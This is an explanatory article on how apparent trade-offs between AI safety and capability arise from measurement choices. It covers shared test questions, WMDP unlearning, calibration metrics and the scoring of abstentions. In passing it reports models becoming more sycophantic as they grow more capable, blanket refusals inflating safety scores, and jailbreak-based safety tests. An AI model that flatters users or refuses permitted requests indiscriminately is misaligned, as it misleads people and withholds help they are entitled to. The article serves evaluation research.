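# When apparent trade-offs between AI safety and capability come from how they are measured

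## What a trade-off claim says and how it is usually measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through many tests before and after release. Some tests measure capability, or how well a model performs tasks or answers questions. Others measure safety, a loose term for avoiding harmful, dishonest and unreliable behaviour. Researchers who compare the two often find that the models with the best capability scores have poor safety scores, or that a model loses some of its skill after its developer trains it to be safer. They usually call this a trade-off between safety and capability. In a number of documented cases, though, the apparent trade-off comes from how the researchers built the tests or chose the models.

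A typical capability test is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every model they studied the same 500 MMLU questions, so a model with 400 right answers would score 80%. For one of their safety tests, they put 50 requests that a model should refuse inside three published jailbreaks, which are texts designed to stop a model from refusing. A grader then judged how far each model complied. Researchers commonly flip the results of such tests so that a higher number means safer behaviour. If 12% of attacks succeed, for example, the safety score is 88%. Safety scores below follow this convention unless stated otherwise.

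### Three claims under one word

The weakest kind of trade-off claim is a negative correlation across existing models. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots in education, reports a correlation of −0.83 between scores for practical teaching and scores for safety across nine models. Leaving out any one model kept the figure between −0.88 and −0.79. The paper concludes that the two requirements "behave as competing objectives" and suggests that training models to refuse makes them less open as teachers. The leave-one-out check rules out a single odd model as the cause, but it can't establish whether refusal training is responsible, since the models differ in many other ways, or whether someone could build a model that does well at both.

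A stronger claim concerns one model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax", which other authors call the safety tax, as

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. If the score falls from 70 to 66, the tax is four points. Because the starting model is the same on both sides of the subtraction, the comparison can support a causal conclusion. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, insist on this difference: researchers who want to make causal claims should vary one training step and hold the base model, the data and the test protocol as constant as they can.

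Even a well-measured safety tax applies only to one method used on one model. Another method might achieve the same safety while lowering the capability score by one point instead of four. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) overlooks this when it defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition assumes that the loss is inevitable, which has to be tested by experiment.

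The strongest claim is that, with everything else held fixed, nobody can get more safety without accepting less capability. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this sort about models that control robots, describing "fundamental safety-capability trade-offs". A safety check takes time to compute, and in a situation that unfolds within milliseconds, a correct decision may arrive too late to be useful. Since the limit in this argument depends on time, a faster chip or a check that needs less computation could move it.

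Engineers often draw such limits as a frontier, the set of systems that no other system in the comparison beats on one score without doing worse on the other. A frontier through existing systems can only slope downward, because the definition excludes any system that another beats on both scores. Among the systems that remain, higher capability always goes with lower safety. Since this slope follows from the definition, it doesn't show what developers could build next.

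Eight invented models show how poorly a correlation between safety and capability can reflect the limit on achieving both. The developers of A to D could all have reached a safety score of 95 without losing any capability, but those with the more capable models put less work into safety. The developers of E to H, however, each have a fixed training budget (80, 100, 120 and 140 points), and every point they put into safety leaves one less for capability.

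| Model | Capability | Safety | Highest safety its developer could reach at that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 95 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 95 |
| E | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| F | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| G | 62 | 58 | 58 |
| H | 75 | 65 | 65 |

The usual summary of such data is a rank correlation, also called Spearman's rho (ρ), which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at the order. One ranks the models on each score, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes, for n models without ties,

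ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is +1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Ranked from lowest to highest, models A to D are 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 4, 3, 1, 2 on safety. The squared differences between these ranks are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. For models E to H, ρ is +1.

A researcher who had only the two columns of scores would therefore report a strong trade-off where there is no limit, and would report that safety and capability rise together where there is one. The developer of D can add 25 points of safety without losing capability, while the developer of H loses some capability for every point of safety added.

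Biologists met this problem long ago in animals that divide limited food between uses such as growth and reproduction. They use a "Y-model", in which an organism acquires resources (the stem of the Y) and then splits them between two traits (the arms). Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues (2013) explain in *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* that when individuals differ a lot in how much they acquire and little in how they split it, the two traits correlate positively across the population even though each individual faces a trade-off.

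A little algebra shows where the sign changes. Let a developer have budget B and spend a share a of it on capability, so that capability is aB and safety is (1 − a)B. If budgets and shares vary independently, the covariance of the two scores is

m(1 − m)s² − v(μ² + s²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the share, and μ and s² the mean and variance of the budget. With the four budgets of E to H (mean 110, variance 500) and an even split on average, the first term is 125. The second term overtakes it only when the standard deviation of the share exceeds about ten percentage points. Below that, the correlation is positive, and the limit is invisible in it.

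Two traits in nature can also be negatively correlated without a trade-off between them. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, describes how growth and reproduction in oaks were negatively correlated because the climate affected both, not because they competed for biomass. It recommends identifying the constraint before calling a correlation a trade-off. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis in which studies of living animals often found little or no evidence of the trade-offs that theory predicts, possibly because well-fed individuals do better at everything.

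AI models differ in resources at least as much as animals do. Some studies compare models with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to models with several hundred billion. A comparison across such a range could hide a real trade-off as easily as suggest a false one.

### The method of correlating safety with capability

Later work on the subject usually starts from the comparison that Ren, Basart and colleagues made in *Safetywashing* (2024). They were mainly worried about the reverse of a trade-off. If a safety test mostly measures capability, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

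They began with a matrix of results, with one row for each model and one column for each of twelve capability tests, among them MMLU and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test would dominate merely because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of the twelve columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, and each model's weighted sum is its capability score:

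capability of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test. Among 26 chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. As a last step, Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score. They write it as a percentage, so that −66.8% stands for ρ = −0.668.

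| Safety test | Behaviour that earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions about people when the passage contains the answer | +76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the passage leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
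| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help in making biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS measures capability about as well as the capability tests do. But sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, and the correlation was almost the same (−65.6%) for base models, which have not yet had chat training. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of a model's tendencies may not, though they warn against trusting this distinction without measuring.

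The correlations differ in sign, which is a reason for caution. The two halves of BBQ come from the same project on social bias, yet their correlations have opposite signs. For calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% under one common formula and 20.1% under another. The MACHIAVELLI figure may be partly due to the fact that a model has to play a game competently before it can do much harm in it.

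The sample of 26 models is also small. If the models were independent draws, the usual approximation would give a 95% interval of about −66% to +2% for the ambiguous BBQ figure. The interval for sycophancy, about −84% to −38%, excludes zero. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family resemble one another.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and again found mixed results. Ethics tests correlated positively with capability, while tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with it. But a correlation between two tests may partly reflect how they are scored. In a regression on three groups of tests, a shared scoring format (multiple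 choice, exact match, or another model as judge) predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's actual circumstances, safety changed little between weaker and stronger recent models from the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash, and its average score for avoiding harm was 0.11 points higher.

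### Measurement artifacts and how to find them

A measurement artifact is a relationship between two scores that disappears or reverses when the scoring, the questions or the sample of models changes but the models' behaviour does not. A researcher can therefore test for one by changing the measurement, holding behaviour fixed, and checking whether the relationship remains. The researcher can apply a new scoring rule to the existing answers, but has to run the same models again if the questions change.

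Wang and colleagues applied the test to R-Judge, in which a model reads logs of what an AI agent did and labels each log safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rates on safe and unsafe logs, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe logs that a model labels safe, had a correlation of only +0.16 when calculated from the same labels. The sample of models can matter as much as the metric. Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge specificity with results on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which they at first took for a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

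This kind of argument has a precedent in the dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric. When the same outputs were scored with smoother metrics, performance improved gradually with model size.

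*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) answers that a smoother metric can be a worse one. For example, suppose two models have no knowledge of the answers to a set of four-option questions. One always assigns all its probability to the first option, and the other spreads it evenly. On the Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the first gets 1.5 and the second 0.75, so the metric shows a large improvement with no gain in knowledge. In the same data, only the largest model beat random guessing, which the paper counts as evidence that emergence is real. A later review, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), argues that some, but not all, emergence is a mirage.

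For safety and capability too, a relationship that disappears under a different metric is an artifact only if the new metric measures the intended behaviour at least as well as the old one. Exposing an artifact removes one piece of evidence for a trade-off but does not prove that no trade-off exists. The limit may still be there, as it was for models E to H, even though their scores did not show it. Sometimes there was little evidence to begin with. In a ten-model audit by Ulurmak and Kurban, the interval for the correlation between capability and resistance to repeated attacks ranged from negative to positive.

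Apparent trade-offs can be artifacts of measurement for several reasons. Two scores may share questions, or one quantity may enter both formulas, which relates the scores by arithmetic alone. Scoring "I don't know" as a failure on the capability test and a success on the safety test lowers cautious models' capability scores and raises their safety scores. A model that starts refusing more requests of every kind looks safer and less useful, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some safety tests count skill as danger, and some count a failed attempt at harm as safe behaviour. Questions that almost every model gets right or wrong can hide differences between models, and questions chosen because one particular model failed them can bias the comparison. The choice of models can have the same effects, for instance when a study includes only the leading ones. In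 work on robustness and fairness, the definition of the goal may rule out perfect accuracy for any model.

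## Shared questions and shared terms

The simplest measurement artifact arises when the same quantity enters both scores. Suppose that models differ in how readily they refuse requests, and that each refusal raises the safety score and lowers the capability score. Call this readiness U, so that

safety = A + U

capability = B − U,

where A is everything else that helps a model on the safety test and B is everything else that helps it on the capability test. Suppose also that A, B and U vary independently from model to model. Developers who improve A then have no reason to expect a loss in B.

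The two scores correlate all the same. Their covariance is

cov(A + U, B − U) = cov(A, B) − cov(A, U) + cov(U, B) − var(U),

and independence makes the first three terms zero, which leaves −var(U). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = −var(U) / √[(var(A) + var(U)) × (var(B) + var(U))].

If all three variances are equal, the correlation is −0.5. It strengthens to −0.8 if U has four times the variance of either A or B, and weakens to −0.2 if U has a quarter of it. With 26 models, the number in the study by Ren and colleagues, a correlation of −0.5 has a p-value of about 0.01, so most researchers would call it significant. Adding more models would give a more precise estimate of the same misleading correlation.

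The same algebra shows that a shared term can hide a positive relationship between A and B. Even when cov(A, B) is positive, the covariance of the scores is negative if var(U) is larger than cov(A, B).

Karl Pearson described this effect for ratios in 1897. When the lengths of two unrelated bones are each divided by the length of a third, the two ratios correlate, because a short third bone makes both of them large. Pearson's approximate formula is like the one above, except that the sign is positive and squared coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) replace the variances. For three equally variable bones, it gives a correlation of +0.5.

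In the extreme case, A and B drop out because both scores come from a single set of questions, with every refusal counted as safe and every answer as helpful. A model that refuses 30% of the questions is then 30% safe and 70% helpful. The two scores always add up to 100%, so their correlation is exactly −1 for any group of models whose refusal rates differ, whatever the questions are about. OR-Bench, a test of wrongful refusals, avoids this by sorting one pool of requests into harmful and harmless ones, although a general readiness to refuse still affects both scores.

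### When only some of the questions overlap

Few researchers would use the same questions for both scores on purpose, but a small overlap is easy to miss. Imagine a capability test of 1,000 questions, 100 of which also make up a safety test that counts refusals as safe. On the capability test, an answer to one of these 100 questions counts as a success and a refusal as a failure. If r is the share of them that a model refuses and θ is its score on the other 900,

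safety = r

capability = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − r).

Suppose r varies between models with standard deviation 0.30, and θ varies independently with standard deviation 0.05. Refusals then contribute 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 to the spread of the capability scores, and ability contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The standard deviation of capability is √(0.030² + 0.045²) = 0.054, and its correlation with safety is −0.030/0.054, or about −0.55. A tenth of the questions can produce this correlation because refusal rates vary six times as much as ability.

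The effect would be weaker if the shared questions required a correct answer rather than any answer. With an average ability of 70% and an average refusal rate of 50%, the correlation would be about −0.40.

The table shows how the result depends on the size of the overlap and on how much the models differ in ability, under the original rule that any answer counts.

| Share of the capability test that overlaps | Correlation if ability has SD 0.05 | Correlation if ability has SD 0.20 |
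|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| 5% | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| 10% | −0.55 | −0.16 |
| 20% | −0.83 | −0.35 |

The same overlap matters much more among models of similar ability, so it affects a comparison of only a few leading models more than a comparison of models of all sizes.

Removing the 100 shared questions from the capability test leaves only θ, so the correlation drops to zero even though the models behave the same way. In practice, a model that refuses many of the shared questions may also refuse some of the other 900. The correlation would then remain after the removal, and it would reflect a loss that users notice.

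### Removing dangerous knowledge

Overlap between safety and capability tests is harder to avoid when the safety goal is for a model to lack certain knowledge. To measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected questions on topics that border on dangerous work in biology, chemistry and computer security. The published version has 3,668 questions, each with four options. A model counts as safer the closer its accuracy is to the 25% that guessing would give.

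Across ordinary models, this safety score is close to an inverted capability score. The correlation with capability that Ren and colleagues found for the biology questions (−87.5%) is similar to those for computer security (−86.0%) and chemistry (−81.1%). General knowledge raises a model's capability score but lowers its safety score, because a model that has learned more about everything has also learned more about viruses and malware. Ren and colleagues regard the negative correlation as obvious for a test of this kind.

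Li and colleagues then tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from finished models, a procedure known as unlearning. Their method, RMU, continues training on two kinds of text. The "forget" texts include the biology papers behind the WMDP questions, and the "retain" texts come from Wikipedia. Training minimises

average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the forget texts + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain texts.

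Here M(t) is the model's activations (its internal numbers) at one layer when it reads the word t, and M₀(t) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activations should move along it, and α sets the weight of the retain texts. The first term scrambles the model's processing of dangerous material, and the second keeps its activations on the retain texts close to those of the original model.

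On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the computer security questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Li and colleagues used MMLU to measure how much the model's other abilities declined, and the overall score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. But MMLU's 57 subjects include virology and computer security. Accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and on computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. Accuracy on college biology, a related subject, fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

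The share of the one-point loss that comes from virology and computer security depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each question or to each subject. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. After RMU, the model gave 44 fewer right answers in virology and 20 fewer in computer security. One point on the whole test is about 140 questions, so these 64 answers account for roughly 46% of the loss. If all 57 subjects count equally, the drops of 26.5 points in virology and 20.0 points in computer security lower the average by (26.5 + 20.0)/57 = 0.82 points, or 82% of the loss. Li and colleagues do not state which average they used. Since they rounded the overall scores to one decimal, the share could be from 41% to 51% by question and from 74% to 91% by subject.

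Without the two subjects, the drop in MMLU score after RMU shrinks from 1.0 points to about 0.55 when averaged by question, or 0.2 when averaged by subject. These figures better estimate how much other knowledge the model lost. The loss in virology is still real, because MMLU covers introductory virology, which a nursing student needs and which Li and colleagues wanted to keep. They conclude that their method "unlearns too much", and they blame using Wikipedia as the retain text, because it gives the method no way to tell basic virology from the dangerous kind. The artifact comes from using the overall score to measure general ability, so that forgetting about viruses counts both as a safety gain and as a decline in the whole model.

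### Telling overlap from damage

The subject scores also help identify methods that do real harm. The first release of the WMDP paper used CUT, an earlier form of RMU that moved activations in a direction built from topic keywords instead of a random one. Li and colleagues compared CUT with three older unlearning methods, SCRUB, LLMU and SSD. The table's last column gives the share of the overall MMLU loss that comes from virology and computer security, weighted first by question and then by subject.

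| Zephyr-7B, first release | WMDP biology | Virology | Computer security | College biology | All of MMLU | Share from the two subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 58.5 | |
| CUT | 29.3 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 29% / 50% |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 41.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 2% / 3% |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 2% / 3% |
| SSD | 55.2 | 40.4 | 55.0 | 48.6 | 41.5 | 1% / 2% |

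After LLMU, the model scored 13.3 points lower on MMLU, and the drop would have been just as large without the virology and computer security questions. It scored only 6 points lower on the dangerous biology that LLMU was supposed to remove. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that shares no questions with WMDP, the model's score fell from 7.33 to 1.00 after LLMU but only to 7.20 after CUT. The loss of capability from LLMU and SSD is real damage that would appear whatever questions were chosen.

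CUT did wider damage in the larger Yi-34B. Accuracy on college computer science fell from 67% to 52%, and virology and computer security accounted for only 16% of the overall loss counted by question, or 30% counted by subject. Li and colleagues also tested RMU on ordinary MMLU subjects. When they removed international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell even further, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics had a much smaller effect on econometrics, which fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

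A loss can also remain after researchers exclude the overlapping subjects from the test. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) removed economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B with a modified version of RMU and measured capability only on the remaining MMLU subjects. They repeated this at each layer from the third to the last. Among the layers where all three removed topics fell close to guessing, the best result on the remaining subjects was 45.2%, down from 58.9%. Shared questions can't explain this loss of nearly 14 points, because it occurred on subjects they didn't try to remove. Better settings might reduce the loss, since they reused the settings from their WMDP experiments almost unchanged.

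Their work also shows how an overlap in the training texts can produce what looks like a steep trade-off between safety and capability. They replaced the Wikipedia text with WMDP's own retain texts on biology and computer security, which should have specified more precisely what to keep. At most layers, the model then kept almost all of the dangerous knowledge, with accuracy on the biology questions above 60%. At the two layers where that accuracy fell close to chance, MMLU accuracy also dropped sharply, to about 30%.

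Dang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to overlap between the two sets of texts. On average, a forget text contained 20.8% of the words in a retain text for biology and 27.5% for computer security. Common words such as "the" inflate these figures, and for pairs of neighbouring words the overlap was 5.5% and 12.3%. Still, the method had to scramble and preserve some of the same material. Unlike a shared test question, this overlap changes how the model behaves, so it isn't a measurement artifact. But it comes from the choice of texts and doesn't show that biology is inseparable from knowledge of bioweapons.

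More recent work separates the two scores from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after deleting documents about dangerous biology from the training data. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They split MMLU into one score for the 53 subjects outside biology and another for high-school and college biology, which a safe model should still know. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because these subjects overlap with WMDP.

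The filtered models did no worse on unrelated knowledge than a model with the same design and amount of training but unfiltered data. Since the researchers controlled what differed between the models, this is much better evidence of how safety measures affect capability than a correlation across finished models. However, if the filter also removed the virology that a medical student needs, neither of the two MMLU scores would show that loss.

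O'Brien and colleagues also dealt with a less visible shared term, skill at multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows no biology can get 46% of the WMDP biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. A model that is good at such tricks will look dangerous on WMDP and capable on MMLU. To reduce this effect, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and they compared the probability it assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

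The content of the questions can also make a test of dangerous knowledge partly a test of general skill. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched WMDP's forget texts for the longer words in each correct answer, to check whether the texts contain what the questions ask about. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions.

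Even when a text matched a question, it often taught nothing relevant to it. Hu and colleagues read the first five matches in computer security and found that the text taught something relevant in one. In another, the question asked for the output of a short C program that computes a checksum, but the text only contained the word "checksum" in an error message. They estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to 10 to 15% of the computer security questions. This estimate is rough, because with one genuine match in five, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

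To answer the checksum question, a model has to trace a program step by step, which is an ordinary programming skill. If unlearning damages that skill, the model will look safer on WMDP and less capable on any test of computer science, even if it remembers everything it read about hacking. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is how RMU lowers accuracy on the computer security questions much more than their own method, which lowered it by only about 3 to 5 points. On their account, RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole field, including questions whose answers the forget texts don't contain.

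### When a shared term creates agreement

If the shared quantity enters both scores with the same sign, it creates a positive correlation between them. This can make a capable model look safe, or hide a real loss of safety. The clearest example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A doctor using a model, for instance, needs to know whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

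A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another is the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error, which is calculated after grouping the answers by confidence. It is the square root of the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers. Lower is better on both measures.

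The correlations with accuracy mentioned earlier were 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error, both for chat models on MMLU. The gap was wider for base models, at 98.6% for the Brier score and 2.5% for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score in two. If p(c) is the share of right answers among those given with confidence c, then

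Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as a model's answers become more reliably right. Higher accuracy therefore improves the Brier score even if the model's calibration does not improve.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time before chat training and always states a confidence of 70%. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score, the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After training, it is right 85% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure. The calibration part is now 0.10² = 0.01 and the refinement part is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the Brier score has improved to about 0.14 even though the model has become overconfident. Anyone who used the Brier score as the safety score would report that safety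 and capability had risen together. Something similar may happen in practice, since Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models.

They recommend using RMS calibration error instead, even for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where they grant that the Brier score may isolate calibration. This removes the shared term by leaving out the refinement part of the Brier score, but that part contains more than accuracy. For example, two models could both be right 70% of the time. One always states a confidence of 70%. The other states 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the rest, and is right at those rates. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this difference, with the second model scoring 0.17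 and the first a worse 0.21.

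## How "I don't know" is scored

A model that can tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones can do more than state a low confidence. It can abstain, which means declining to answer because it is unsure, for instance by saying "I don't know". (Refusing a request because it is harmful is another matter.) A factual question then has three possible outcomes. Let C be the share of questions that a model gets right, E the share it gets wrong and A the share on which it abstains, so that C + E + A = 1. Researchers build several scores from these shares:

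accuracy over all questions = C

accuracy over attempted questions = C / (C + E)

error rate = E

net score = C − L × E, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose a study uses C as its capability score and 1 − E as its safety score. If a model would have guessed right with probability p but abstains instead, its expected capability score on that question drops by p and its expected safety score rises by 1 − p. On 100 hard questions where p is 10%, abstaining every time loses about 10 right answers and avoids about 90 wrong ones. The model scores as safer and less capable, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

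### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most capability tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. Abstaining earns 0, while an answer earns, on average, its probability of being right, which is above zero for at least one possible answer.

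OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives the example of asking a model for someone's birthday when it doesn't have the answer. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, but would still outscore a model that always answers "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades each response on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An invented answer can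 therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know" on WildBench too.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t along with the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model that answers with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.) At a threshold of 0 the penalty disappears and the score is ordinary accuracy. In the other direction, a penalty of L corresponds to a threshold of L/(1 + L).

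### One comparison under different rules

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible with as few wrong answers as possible. Others often report only accuracy. The first three rows of the table give results that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models to show what accuracy alone leaves out. The other rows are calculated from these results, with net scores in points per 100 questions.

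| Score | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy over all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| Net score, penalty of 1 (threshold 50%) | −4 | −51 |
| Net score, penalty of 3 (threshold 75%) | −56 | −201 |
| Net score, penalty of 9 (threshold 90%) | −212 | −651 |

GPT-5-thinking-mini leads on every score except accuracy over all questions, where o4-mini's two-point lead makes caution seem to reduce capability. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives 2 more right answers but also 49 more wrong ones, so it falls behind once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04 points. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 4%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who wants to hear guesses with a 4% chance of being right.

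The other scores also have faults. Accuracy over attempted questions would give 100% to a model that answered one easy question correctly and abstained on the rest. With a penalty of 1 or more for each wrong answer, both models score below zero, which is worse than the zero earned by a program that always says "I don't know".

### Withheld answers and lost knowledge

The two-point gap could mean either that GPT-5-thinking-mini knows less than o4-mini or that it withholds answers it would have got right. One way to find out is to make both models answer every question. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. With ordinary prompts, it got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.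 GPT-5-mini, which had looked less capable, now got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference.

GPT-5-mini had also abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. Under the new instructions, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and got about 6 more right, a success rate of 9% on the added questions. Its success rate was 43% on the questions it had attempted without being pushed.

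Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, applied the same check to one model before and after training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using a reward called binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A second model compares each response with documents from the web. The response earns 1 if the documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. Since no document contradicts "I don't know", an abstention earns as much as a right answer. A separate training term keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that it still gives the right answers it gave before.

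The table shows results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from figures Chen and colleagues report.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
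| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when told to answer everything | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

After training, accuracy over all questions fell by 2.4 points on PopQA and 4.6 points on GPQA. Training could have erased knowledge or made the model answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly. To find out which, Chen and colleagues separately measured accuracy when the model had to give an answer. That accuracy was no lower after training than before, so the model had kept its knowledge.

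In normal use, the trained model still answers slightly fewer questions correctly. Per 1,000 PopQA questions, it gives about 24 fewer right answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. The ratio is less favourable on GPQA, where the model loses one right answer for roughly every five wrong ones it avoids.

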